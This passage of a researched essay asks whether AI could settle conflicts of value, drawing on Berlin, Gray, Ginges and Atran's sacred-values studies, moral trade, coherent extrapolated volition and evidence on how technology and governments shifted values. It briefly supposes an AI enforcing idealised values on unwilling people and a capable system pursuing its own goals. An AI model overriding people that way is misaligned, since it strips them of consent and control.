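DeepMind's volunteers lost nothing if the group statement went against them, and the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Parties to a war have much more at stake, and so more reason to manipulate the process. Tessler and colleagues note that people can gain by exaggerating their ratings, and that rankings make this harder. But in the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that any ranked voting rule under which three or more options can win will sometimes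 reward a voter for lying, unless one voter always decides. A militia that knew how the machine worked could submit a more extreme opinion than it held, in the hope of moving the compromise closer to its real position.

Agreeing on a text also does not make the parties keep to it. The peacebuilders called for a ceasefire in the summer of 2024, but Israel and Hamas did not reach one until January 2025, through American, Egyptian and Qatari mediators, and it collapsed in March.

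The 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel show how much of a mediator's work AI might take over. Jimmy Carter's team wrote a draft, asked each side to criticise it and then revised it, producing 23 versions in 13 days. The Habermas Machine follows nearly the same procedure and could produce 23 drafts in minutes. But Carter could also promise both countries billions of dollars in aid, and American soldiers later joined the force that still monitors the Sinai border.

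## Whether conflicts of value have a solution to be found

Jimmy Carter could help Egypt and Israel with aid and soldiers because their dispute was mainly about land and security. No amount of aid would settle an argument about whether a doctor may help a patient die, and Gray argues in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* that no amount of intelligence would either.

The essay, from April 2026, reviews *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis. Mallaby describes the business plan that Hassabis and his colleague Mustafa Suleyman wrote for DeepMind. They believed that AGI was the solution to society's problems, which had become too complex for human brains and slow organisations. These problems ranged from stabilising capitalism after the 2008 financial crisis to feeding a growing population.

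Gray objects that they took the list of problems for granted. Many socialists and environmentalists did not want capitalism stabilised, because they thought the crash showed the need for a different system. Such disagreements go well beyond economics. A rising divorce rate may be a symptom of family breakdown or a sign that women have more power. A society in which assisted dying is normal may be better, because people suffer less and have more control over their lives, or worse, because it cheapens the lives of people others consider better off dead. "What counts as a problem is a value judgement, not a matter of fact," Gray writes, and he concludes that conflicts of values "are not technically soluble problems".

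Engineers who want to desalinate water with less electricity can measure whether they have succeeded. An AI system told to solve divorce, by contrast, would first have to know whether to make it rarer, easier or neither. Someone could give it a target, and a more capable system would reach that target sooner, but people who rejected the target would not regard reaching it as a solution.

Gray says little about how much of a moral dispute is about facts. Many opponents of assisted dying fear that relatives will pressure old and disabled people to die. Suppose an AI system examined every assisted death in a country over ten years and found strong evidence that such pressure was very rare. This would give opponents who had no other objection good reason to change their minds, but not those who think it is always wrong to end an innocent life. AI could therefore shrink the dispute, perhaps by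 a lot, and Gray's argument would apply to the disagreement that remained.

It also shows only that the disagreement would continue, not that the conflict would. Dutch Catholics and Protestants still disagree about the authority of the Pope, but they no longer have reason to fight about it.

### Values with no common measure

Gray's argument draws on the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin, the subject of a book Gray published in 1995. Berlin defended value pluralism, the view that there are many real values, that they can conflict, and that no single ranking of them is correct. He called the opposing view monism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as three assumptions: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. The expectation that AI will discover the solution to every conflict of value depends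 on all three.

Isaiah Berlin denied that every conflict of value has a solution to be found. He thought that liberty can conflict with equality, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness, even when nobody has misunderstood either value. For example, a judge may have to decide whether to release a dying murderer who has served five years of a twenty-year sentence. Mercy favours letting him die at home, and justice favours keeping him in prison. Even a judge who understands both values perfectly may have to sacrifice some of one for the other.

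Berlin also held that values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for weighing them against each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) gives the example of choosing a career. A student deciding between teaching and surgery may find that neither is better for her. The two might be exactly equal, but the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a way to distinguish equality from incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose the teaching job improves by paying £500 a year more. If the two careers had been exactly equal, teaching would now be better than surgery. If the student still can't say that it is, the careers were incommensurable rather than equal.

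An AI adviser could choose for her only by adopting a weighting she does not have. Tasioulas concludes there may be no optimising function for AI to find in such cases. He still thinks some choices are better than others. Some careers would be worse for the student than both teaching and surgery, and a good adviser could rule them out. An AI system might also tell the judge about a secure hospice, which would be more merciful than a cell without freeing the prisoner. That could be an improvement, but the judge would still have to choose between the hospice and release.

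Some AI researchers hope to avoid the difficulty of conflicting values by counting preferences. Tasioulas criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell for defining the right action as the one that best fulfils people's preferences overall. Under that rule, the wishes of enough bloodthirsty Roman spectators could outweigh the wish of a few Christians not to be eaten by lions. A single measure produces an answer to every dispute, but only people who accept the measure have a reason to accept the answer.

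Berlin may have been wrong. He based his pluralism partly on the ordinary experience of having to choose between ultimate ends, and a utilitarian can reply that this experience shows only that we have not yet found the right weights for them. People likewise disagreed about which of two rooms was hotter before they had thermometers. This reply is hard to rule out, but people came to trust thermometers because the readings matched what they felt and predicted when water would freeze, and nobody has proposed a comparable test for a measure of mercy and justice.

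Berlin held that the idea of a world in which all good things coexist is incoherent. "We are doomed to choose, and every choice may entail an irreparable loss," he writes in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*. But he also thought that people could soften these conflicts by balancing claims and compromising, and that their first public duty was to avoid extreme suffering.

### Offering money for what people hold sacred

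Philosophers can argue about whether values have a common measure, but psychologists can test whether people will accept money for them. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

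All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the survey, but some said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify it. The researchers called these people moral absolutists and treated the issue as a sacred value for them. Forty-six per cent of the settlers were absolutists on giving up any of the Land of Israel, as were 54 per cent of the students on both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return, and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees on the right of return.

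Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal. A third of them, chosen at random, read a deal that contained only the painful compromise. For another third the researchers added a material benefit, and for the rest they added a symbolic concession by the other side. These are three of the six deals they used:

| Participants | Compromise | Added benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
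| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return, which is sacred to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

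In Fearon's model, adding money to an offer can only make it more attractive. As the model predicts, the added benefit reduced opposition among participants who were not absolutists. But it made the absolutists angrier and more disgusted at the deal, and increased their support for opposing it violently. In some versions the added benefit was a life free of war or terrorism rather than money, and this also increased the absolutists' opposition.

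Symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' opposition. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students, and the odds of refugees saying they felt joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among the settlers, intense support for violence fell to about a quarter of its previous level. The settlers' deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so the settlers gained nothing material when the Palestinians gave up the right of return. The concessions also did not make people more confident that anyone would carry out the deal. They seem to have worked because the other side had also given up something sacred.

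These surveys were about hypothetical deals. People who say that an offer disgusts them might still accept it, and lower support for violence is far from support for a treaty. The researchers measured settlers' and refugees' support for violence by asking how their own side would react, rather than what they would do themselves. Atran (Library of Social Science, 2018) says that he and his colleagues have also found material offers backfiring in Indonesia, India, Afghanistan and Iran, but those findings come from largely the same group of researchers using similar methods.

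*The price of your soul* describes another experiment, a real-money auction in which people could name a price, up to $100, for signing a document that contradicted one of their own stated views. Most people refused to sell at least some of their views, even though signing would not have bound them to do anything. People tended either to ask for $1 or to refuse to sell at all. Few asked for a price near the limit, so a somewhat higher limit would probably not have changed the results much. However, we can infer little from these refusals about what people would do for a much larger sum.

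AI negotiators that try to find the right price for everything could therefore worsen a dispute over something sacred. A better system would learn which issues people refuse to trade for material gain and search for symbolic concessions instead. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman whom Ginges and colleagues quote, said in 2006 that Israel should "apologize for our tragedy in 1948", and that the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. An AI model could draft that apology, but the words would probably mean little unless an Israeli leader delivered them and accepted the political damage at home.

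### Making a deal without agreeing

People may not need to agree about values to cooperate. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes exchanges that both parties think make the world better, although their moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mainly about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. He agrees to stop eating meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something that matters more to them.

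Moral trade can even work between direct opponents. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. An onlooker points out that their donations will cancel out, so they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, which they both admire.

Suppose Rebecca values a $1,000 donation to gun rights at 10, to gun control at −10 and to Oxfam at 6. Christopher's values are the same, but with the two gun causes reversed. Without a deal, each gives $1,000 to their own side and scores the result as 10 − 10 = 0. If they both give to Oxfam instead, each scores the result as 12. The deal still makes sense if each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, because each would then score the result without a deal as 10 − 5 = 5, which is less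 than 12.

But each side can gain by cheating. If Rebecca gives to Oxfam while Christopher secretly funds gun control, he scores the result as 16 and she scores it as −4. An AI system could easily prevent this by checking receipts. It would help less with what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Rebecca has to believe that Christopher would have funded gun control without the deal, but he might have been about to give to Oxfam anyway, and even he may not know. The prospect of trade can also encourage bad behaviour, because someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it so that a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

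Moral trade already exists on a small scale. Before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to exchange votes. In 2012 another site, Repledge, planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before any trades took place. Ord suspects that it closed because of unresolved legal questions, which better software would not have settled. The Federal Election Commission had split three to three when the founder asked it for advice.

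In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill expect superintelligence to remove many such obstacles. AI delegates could find deals that people would otherwise miss, and unbreakable contracts would reduce the need for trust. How much people gain would still depend on what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods. They also warn that unbreakable contracts would make threats more believable. For example, if Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she could threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her.

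More basically, moral trade often leaves the original question unresolved, even when it helps people who disagree get more of what they value elsewhere. Rebecca and Christopher have stopped wasting $2,000, but Congress still has to pass the gun bill or reject it.

### Terms that people can renegotiate

Some questions need a common rule even if people never agree on the reasons for it. Gray's answer is a modus vivendi, terms on which people who still disagree about values can coexist. In a conversation that Gardels quotes two decades later in *What Comes After Liberalism*, Gray wanted legislatures to bargain over issues such as abortion instead of leaving courts to settle them as matters of fundamental right. The terms could then differ between countries and change over time. He thought that late medieval Europe had managed this in some ways, because none of its many overlapping authorities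 could dominate the rest and so they had to negotiate. He admitted that minorities were persecuted, and the period also included the Hundred Years' War.

Gray agrees that people can live in peace without settling their conflicts of value. He denies only that these conflicts have a correct solution for anyone to find, including a court or an AI system.

The United States has something like a modus vivendi on assisted dying. Oregon has allowed it since 1997, many other states forbid it, and doctors in Oregon may refuse to take part. People on both sides can mostly live by their own values and keep campaigning. This kind of arrangement works less well when one side believes there is a victim. People who regard abortion as murder, for example, will object to it almost as much if it is legal only in the next state.

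Rawls doubted that a modus vivendi would last, because people keep to it only while the balance of power gives them no better choice. If one side becomes stronger, it has a reason to rewrite the terms. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and rapid AI progress could make it more common by shifting power quickly.

In *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's *Two Faces of Liberalism*, Hausheer raises another difficulty. A member of a warrior class might rather die fighting than accept peaceful coexistence, and even moderate groups disagree about where coexistence ends and interference begins. Gray himself argues that what counts as a problem is a value judgement, so the belief that war is a problem must be one too. Gray could reply, much as Hobbes would have, that nearly every way of life needs some peace to survive. That is true, but a peace settlement also has to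 deal with the exceptions.

A modus vivendi may also have to contain more shared morality than Gray expected. Mehta (1997) argues in *Pluralism After Liberalism* that under modern conditions any half-decent modus vivendi will look more liberal than Gray supposes. If several religions share a city, for instance, terms that most people can tolerate will probably have to protect converts, dissenters and people who marry outside their religion.

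### Whether people would agree if they reflected

A more ambitious hope is that people's values only seem to conflict because people are ignorant, make mistakes and have had little time to think. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had grown further together.

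Yudkowsky illustrated the basic idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the AI system has information showing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves his wish better than following his request. The full proposal extends this idea to all of a person's beliefs and reasoning, and then to the person they would like to become. The AI would estimate what everyone would want under these conditions and look for agreement.

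In the case of assisted dying, the AI would work out what each supporter and opponent would think if they knew how often patients come under pressure, had noticed the contradictions in their own views, and had lived for years among people on the other side. If nearly everyone would then favour the same law, the AI would have found agreement that nobody can see today. Yudkowsky did not promise such agreement. His AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohered, and it would need less agreement to refrain from an action than to take it. He later said that the plan was too complicated for anyone to attempt with the first advanced AI.

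In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to doubt that people would converge. Almost everyone values health and wealth today, but both are useful for nearly any purpose, so people can agree about them while having different ultimate aims. Agreement may also result from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of federal pressure, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

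People have also not reflected very much yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever directions they take, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If their paths differ by one degree, the gap grows from about 17 centimetres after ten metres to 1.7 miles after a hundred miles.

If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence might discover them, but they might seem alien to most people, who might refuse to act on them or even to learn them. If there are no such truths, people who start with different values may not end up agreeing. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which of countless new kinds of experience are best.

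The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) raises the same doubt against Yudkowsky. It argues that a person can be idealised in many ways, and that these may lead to different values with nothing to show which result is authoritative. A woman with no firm view about assisted dying might, in one possible future, nurse her father while he begs to die, and in another befriend a disabled neighbour who fears that a new law would make him feel like a burden. She would learn something true in both futures but might come out of them with opposite views.

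Yudkowsky fears that an AI with values slightly different from ours would eventually create a world we would find worthless. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why small differences between people's values would not matter in the same way once those values were taken to their logical conclusions. People share a biology and much of their psychology, which gives some reason to expect their values to stay closer to each other's than to an AI's. But nobody knows how close, and we can't yet test this by giving people centuries to think.

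Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would converge closely enough to create something near the best possible future, perhaps across many galaxies. Peace requires much less agreement. Two neighbours could disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy and still agree not to kill each other over a shrine. Doubts about convergence are therefore a serious objection to putting an AI in charge of humanity's ideal values, but a weaker one to the hope that reflection would make some quarrels less bitter.

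The more immediate difficulty is that actual people would have to accept what their idealised selves had concluded. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and they expect many people to use AI advisers the same way. They compare explaining an idealised person's conclusions to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. People might also understand the conclusions and still prefer their own interests. They estimate that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn, although most could give far more without noticing much difference. An AI that enforced the conclusions anyway would be imposing peace by power, and people who still held their old values would have good reason to resist.

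### Whether greater intelligence brings kindness

In a 2026 column for Arab News, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh suggests that superintelligence might be benevolent by nature and could help people become so too. He suggests that humans connect intelligence with domination because they evolved under scarcity and tribal competition, and that an artificial mind need not inherit those drives. It might discover that cruelty is inefficient and cooperation works better. In his experience, the most intelligent people also tend to be among the kindest.

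Rafizadeh may be right about the people he has met, but the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg are counterexamples. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave them intelligence tests, and they all scored above average, with Hermann Göring scoring 138. Rafizadeh also says that he is not using the traditional definition of intelligence, and he associates high intelligence with taking other people's perspectives and disliking needless suffering. If his definition of intelligence includes kindness, then intelligent beings will be kind by definition, but this would not show that a system that is superb at mathematics and strategy will be kind.

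In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any ultimate goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Making a chess program stronger, for example, doesn't give it any goal besides winning. Similarly, a far more capable system could in principle understand human suffering in great detail and use that knowledge only to achieve its own goals.

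Some philosophers reply that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom answers that a system could be extremely good at planning without being rational in that sense, and that its power would come from planning. His thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that developers will build a cruel machine. They might train it to care about people. Rafizadeh himself mentions the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to build something like maternal instincts into AI. Hinton presumably does not expect intelligence alone to produce them.

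The claim that cooperation benefits everyone involved also offers limited reassurance, because it usually holds among parties who need or can hurt each other. A superintelligence might need nothing from people, which is why Goldstein left vastly stronger systems out of his model of bargaining.

Even if a superintelligence cared deeply about everyone, as Rafizadeh hopes, it would still have to decide what kindness requires when a patient asks to die, his daughter wants to respect his wish, and a disabled man fears what a law allowing assisted death would imply about the value of his own life. Caring about all three would not settle how to weigh autonomy against protection. If Berlin was right, even the most benevolent mind would face the same choice as the judge with the dying prisoner.

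### Whether people are better off with some conflict

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe would not want conflicts of value settled permanently, even if AI could do it. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and *On the Political* (2005), she argues that every political consensus excludes somebody, and that calling it rational makes the exclusion harder to challenge. When the main parties agree too closely, voters who feel they have no real choice may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. She wants democracies to keep their conflicts but turn enemies into adversaries, who try to defeat each other while accepting each other's right to compete. In her view, a society without such conflict would be worse because people could not contest how those in power ran it.

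Mouffe's account of what goes wrong under consensus does not fit every case. America's parties were further apart in 2016 than they had been for decades, but voters still elected Donald Trump, whose crowds chanted for his opponent's imprisonment. The political adversaries in Mouffe's proposal also have to share a commitment to liberty and equality, even if they interpret those values differently, so her proposal depends on some agreement about values.

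She is more convincing about why disagreement is worth protecting. In the 1830s, most white Americans regarded people who demanded an immediate end to slavery as dangerous troublemakers. An AI that had brought voters at the time to a consensus might well have silenced the abolitionists and left slavery in place.

But this is a reason to keep people free to disagree, and Mouffe does not defend killing. Britain ended slavery in most of its empire by an Act of Parliament in 1833, after decades of petitions and a large slave revolt in Jamaica, whereas the United States ended it through a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Someone who hopes AI will prevent wars can accept everything Mouffe says about the value of disagreement.

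## How far technology and governments have changed values before

A conflict of values would also end if one side's values changed. In 1800 many British gentlemen believed that honour could oblige them to fight a duel, and by 1860 hardly any did. Technologies and governments helped cause such changes long before AI, so there is evidence on how far values move, how long that takes, and how often anyone intended the result.

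### How contraception changed sexual morality

Philosophers call it technomoral change when a technology changes moral beliefs or practices. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six ways this happens. A technology can give people new options, or make existing ones easier or harder to choose. It can create new relationships, change what people expect of each other in existing ones, or shift the balance of power between them. It can also change what people perceive, by giving them new information or new ways of picturing the world.

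The mechanical ventilator made it possible to keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, which preserved the organs for transplant. Doctors then had to decide whether this was permissible, and the debate led to a new definition of death. Ultrasound changed how people saw the foetus, but it affected them differently. People who already thought of a foetus as a child saw a tiny human being on the screen, while others saw a patient whose illness they could detect early enough to prevent the birth. A technology can therefore influence both sides of a moral dispute and increase their disagreement.

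Contraception changed sexual values mainly by making sex less risky. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that it cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from more than 85 per cent to less than 5. Before effective contraception, sex outside marriage could ruin a woman financially, and her parish might have to feed the child. Courts also punished it severely. Premarital sex accounted for 69 per cent of all criminal cases in New Haven, Connecticut, between 1710 and 1750, according to *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014).

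American women's sexual behaviour changed before their attitudes to premarital sex did. In 1900 about 6 per cent had had premarital sex by the age of 19. By 1968 about 40 per cent of 19-year-olds had, but only 15 per cent of women told pollsters that it was not wrong, or only sometimes wrong. By 1983, 73 per cent of 19-year-olds had had premarital sex, and 45 per cent of women gave pollsters one of those two answers.

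Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues explain this with a model in which parents teach their daughters to feel shame about premarital sex. Parents make this effort because a birth outside marriage would damage a daughter's chances of a good job and a good husband. When contraception improves, that risk falls and parents teach less shame. A girl also feels less shame when more of her friends are having sex, which speeds up the change.

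The parents in this model want their daughters to do well throughout, and they drop a rule that no longer serves that purpose. If contraception disappeared, they would start teaching shame again. Technology can therefore overturn a moral rule without changing the value behind it, although the daughters do grow up with different feelings about sex.

When the economists add the improvement in contraception to the model, it reproduces the rise in premarital sex. This shows that better contraception could have caused the rise, but not that it did so alone. The consequences of premarital sex can also change without new technology. The French Civil Code of 1804 stopped the authorities from asking who a child's father was, and at about the same time the state told hospitals to accept abandoned babies. By 1816 about 40 per cent of births in Paris were outside marriage. Many of the mothers had probably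 come from elsewhere to give birth where nobody knew them, but the law may well have also changed how people behaved.

Contraception also changed relationships. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in 2002 that American women married later, and were more likely to train as doctors or lawyers, if they could get the pill while young and single. Information mattered too, because birth control campaigners taught people which methods were available and how to use them. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that people interpret new technologies through moral concepts such as reproductive autonomy.

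Some of the results were unplanned. Births outside marriage became more common as contraception improved, because many more unmarried people had sex and some used contraception badly or not at all. Danaher and Sætra report the economist Marina Adshade's argument that this increase made unmarried motherhood more respectable. In 1960, someone could reasonably have predicted that better contraception would reduce the number of unmarried mothers, but they would have been wrong.

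### Television and radio dramas

Television shows people other ways of living without making them easier or harder to adopt. Brazil is a good place to study its effects because fertility there fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991 without any government programme to reduce it. Over the same years, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 per cent.

Brazil's military government backed one network, Rede Globo, because it wanted television to unite the country. Globo's evening soap operas attracted viewers from every class. Several of their writers opposed the regime and filled the plots with working women, adultery and criticism of traditional values. Across 115 of these soap operas, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one.

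Globo's signal reached different places in different years, mostly for political reasons. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) used these differences in timing to compare births across 3,475 areas. Where the signal was available, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 0.6 percentage points lower, or about 6 per cent below the average. There was no clear effect among women under 25, but the drop was 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 44, so women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later.

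Births began to fall only after Globo's signal arrived, which makes it less likely that the network simply expanded into areas where families were already shrinking. Parents in the areas it reached were also more likely to name their children after soap opera characters. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births. The version of the study La Ferrara and colleagues published in 2012 has the same main conclusions.

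The effect was real but fairly small. It was about a quarter of a child per woman, or six per cent of the 1980 fertility rate of 4.4, while the rate fell by one and a half children over the next eleven years. The government wanted the opposite, because the generals hoped to populate remote areas, and for a time the law prohibited advertisements for contraceptives. The census recorded births but not opinions, so it cannot show whether women came to value small families or had always wanted fewer children and now saw that others managed to have fewer.

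In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) surveyed the same women in 180 villages in India from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during that period. In those villages, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons. They also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children. Jensen and Oster estimated that cable closed between 45 and 70 per cent of the gap between rural and urban areas in such attitudes and behaviour.

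That is a surprisingly large change for so short a time, and the finding depends on just 21 villages. Some women may have learned from television which answers an educated interviewer would approve of, though the fall in births makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Three years is also too short a time to tell whether the new attitudes lasted.

Researchers in Rwanda tested whether a radio drama could improve relations between groups that had recently been killing each other. In 1994 the radio station RTLM encouraged the genocide, in which about three-quarters of the Tutsi minority died. Ten years later a Dutch organisation, LaBenevolencija, produced a soap opera called *New Dawn* to promote reconciliation. Censors would have stopped any mention of Hutus and Tutsis, so the writers invented two communities that quarrel over land and government favours. A boy from one and a girl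 from the other defy their leaders and start a youth movement for peace.

Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, randomly assigned some Rwandan communities to listen to the reconciliation drama *New Dawn* for a year and others to listen to a soap opera about health. *New Dawn* did little to change listeners' personal beliefs about the causes of violence and prejudice, but it did change what they thought other Rwandans did and ought to do, for instance about marrying into another group or speaking up when they disagreed.

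The listeners' behaviour changed as well. At the end of the year, each group received a stereo and recordings of the programme to share. Groups that had followed the health drama tended to leave these with a local leader, while those that had followed *New Dawn* were more likely to argue about what to do with them and decide to look after them together.

Paluck concludes that campaigns against prejudice may be more effective if they try to change people's sense of what is normal rather than their private beliefs. This could prevent a good deal of violence, because a man who distrusts his neighbours will probably leave them alone if he thinks everyone would despise him for attacking them. But his conflict with them would remain unresolved, and another radio station could persuade him that everyone now approves of such attacks.

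### Governments that tried to make new people

Some of the Bolsheviks expected to remake humanity. In *Literature and Revolution*, from the early 1920s, Leon Trotsky predicted that people under communism would master their feelings and instincts and create "a higher social biologic type, or, if you please, a superman". He expected the average person to become the equal of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. The Soviet government tried to produce this "new man", who would put the collective before himself and have no need of God, through schools, youth organisations, the press and the arts.

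After twenty years of official atheism in the Soviet Union, about 57 per cent of people aged 16 or over still said in the 1937 census that they were believers. The true figure may have been higher, since they were answering officials of a state that was shooting priests. Stalin's government suppressed the census. Official atheism had a large effect in the long run, since only 31 per cent of Russians called themselves Orthodox Christians in 1991. But by 2008 the share was 72 per cent, according to survey data that the Pew Research Center analysed. Few Russians had started going to church, so the revival may have reflected national identity as much as religious belief.

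Soviet citizens also held fairly ordinary views on money, despite the state's attempt to create a "new Soviet man". In 1990 the economists Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov asked people in Moscow and New York the same questions by telephone. About a third in each city thought it fair for flower sellers to charge more on a holiday, although Soviet citizens had heard speculators denounced for seventy years.

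Communism left clearer traces in East Germany. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked Germans whether the state should provide for people who were unemployed, ill or old. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to say yes, even among people in similar economic circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would disappear in one or two generations.

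Researchers could not separate what East Germans had learned from propaganda from what they had learned by living in a country where the state did provide for people. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann pointed out in 2020 that the regions that became East and West Germany already differed before communism. The future East, for example, had more industrial workers and fewer churchgoers. Wanting a generous state is also different from what Trotsky had in mind, since a person can support generous pensions because he expects to draw one.

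School lessons can shift political opinions when the state chooses its aims carefully. Chinese provinces introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools at different times between 2004 and 2010. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) identified the views that officials wanted the books to encourage, then surveyed about 2,000 Peking University students, some of whom had used the old books and some the new. Those who had used the new books thought better of China's system of government, were more likely to regard it as democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence that they behaved differently was mixed. Students at an elite university are also unusually good at learning the views a textbook promotes, and the researchers surveyed them only a few years after they had read it.

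Nazi schooling left effects that lasted for half a century. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) examined surveys of Germans from 1996 and 2006. Among people who had grown up under Hitler, the share who gave extreme answers to a series of questions about Jews was two to three times as high as in the population overall. Germans who had been adults during the same propaganda were less antisemitic than those who had been children. The effect was strongest in districts where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914, so the regime was partly strengthening a prejudice that already existed. Even so, most people with a Nazi education did not give such answers fifty years later, after living most of their lives after Nazi rule.

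Trying to force children to give up an identity can also strengthen it. After the First World War, Ohio and Indiana banned the teaching of German in elementary schools, hoping to make German-American children more American. Vicky Fouka found in 2020 that the children affected were later more likely to marry other German-Americans and to give their own children distinctively German names, and less likely to volunteer to fight in the Second World War.

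The Nazis taught children to hate a minority, and the Chinese textbooks taught students to approve of their government. Neither result shows that anyone can teach a population to be less selfish. The founders of Israel's kibbutzim came closer to trying that. Members shared property, raised children communally for decades, and had either chosen this life or grown up in it. In experiments with real money that Bradley Ruffle and Richard Sosis published in 2006, kibbutz members cooperated more with anonymous members of their own kibbutz than with strangers from a city. Communal life seems to have made them more generous to each other, or attracted people who already were, but they cooperated with the strangers no more than city people did.

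### Settled adults and new generations

This evidence of change has to fit with the fact that most adults keep much the same outlook for years. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) used survey data from Americans interviewed three times, two years apart. Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 2 out of 7 in the first interview and 4 in the second. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should be close to 4. If she has a settled view and her answers only vary around it, her first two answers should predict the third equally well, and the best guess is about 3.

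Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. For most questions, the answers fitted settled views better than lasting changes of mind. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on questions about public behaviour and prominent issues. However, the study followed each person for only four years, and nobody was making a special effort to change most of these views. The results show that adults seldom change their outlook in ordinary life, but they don't show that adults can't.

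Even if adults rarely change their values, a society's values can change as old people die and young people replace them. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart based a theory on this in 1971, arguing that people prioritize whatever was scarce when they were growing up and mostly keep those priorities for life. Someone who was a child during the Depression or the Second World War would still care most about stable prices and public order as an adult. Someone raised in the prosperous 1950s would take these for granted and care more about free speech and having a say in decisions. Inglehart called the first group materialists and the second postmaterialists.

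In 1970 materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by nearly four to one in the six western European countries Ronald Inglehart studied. By the mid-2000s the two groups were about equal, and each generation had kept roughly the priorities it started with. Critics such as Harold Clarke objected that the survey measured values poorly. It asked people to choose among four national goals, including fighting rising prices, so some people would look more postmaterialist whenever inflation fell. Inglehart accepted that inflation caused short-term swings, but the gap between generations persisted through them.

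Generational replacement changes a population's values slowly. If adult life lasts sixty years, about one adult in sixty is replaced each year. Suppose a fifth of the people dying hold some value and three-fifths of those coming of age do. The share of adults who hold it then rises by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year, or 20 points in thirty years.

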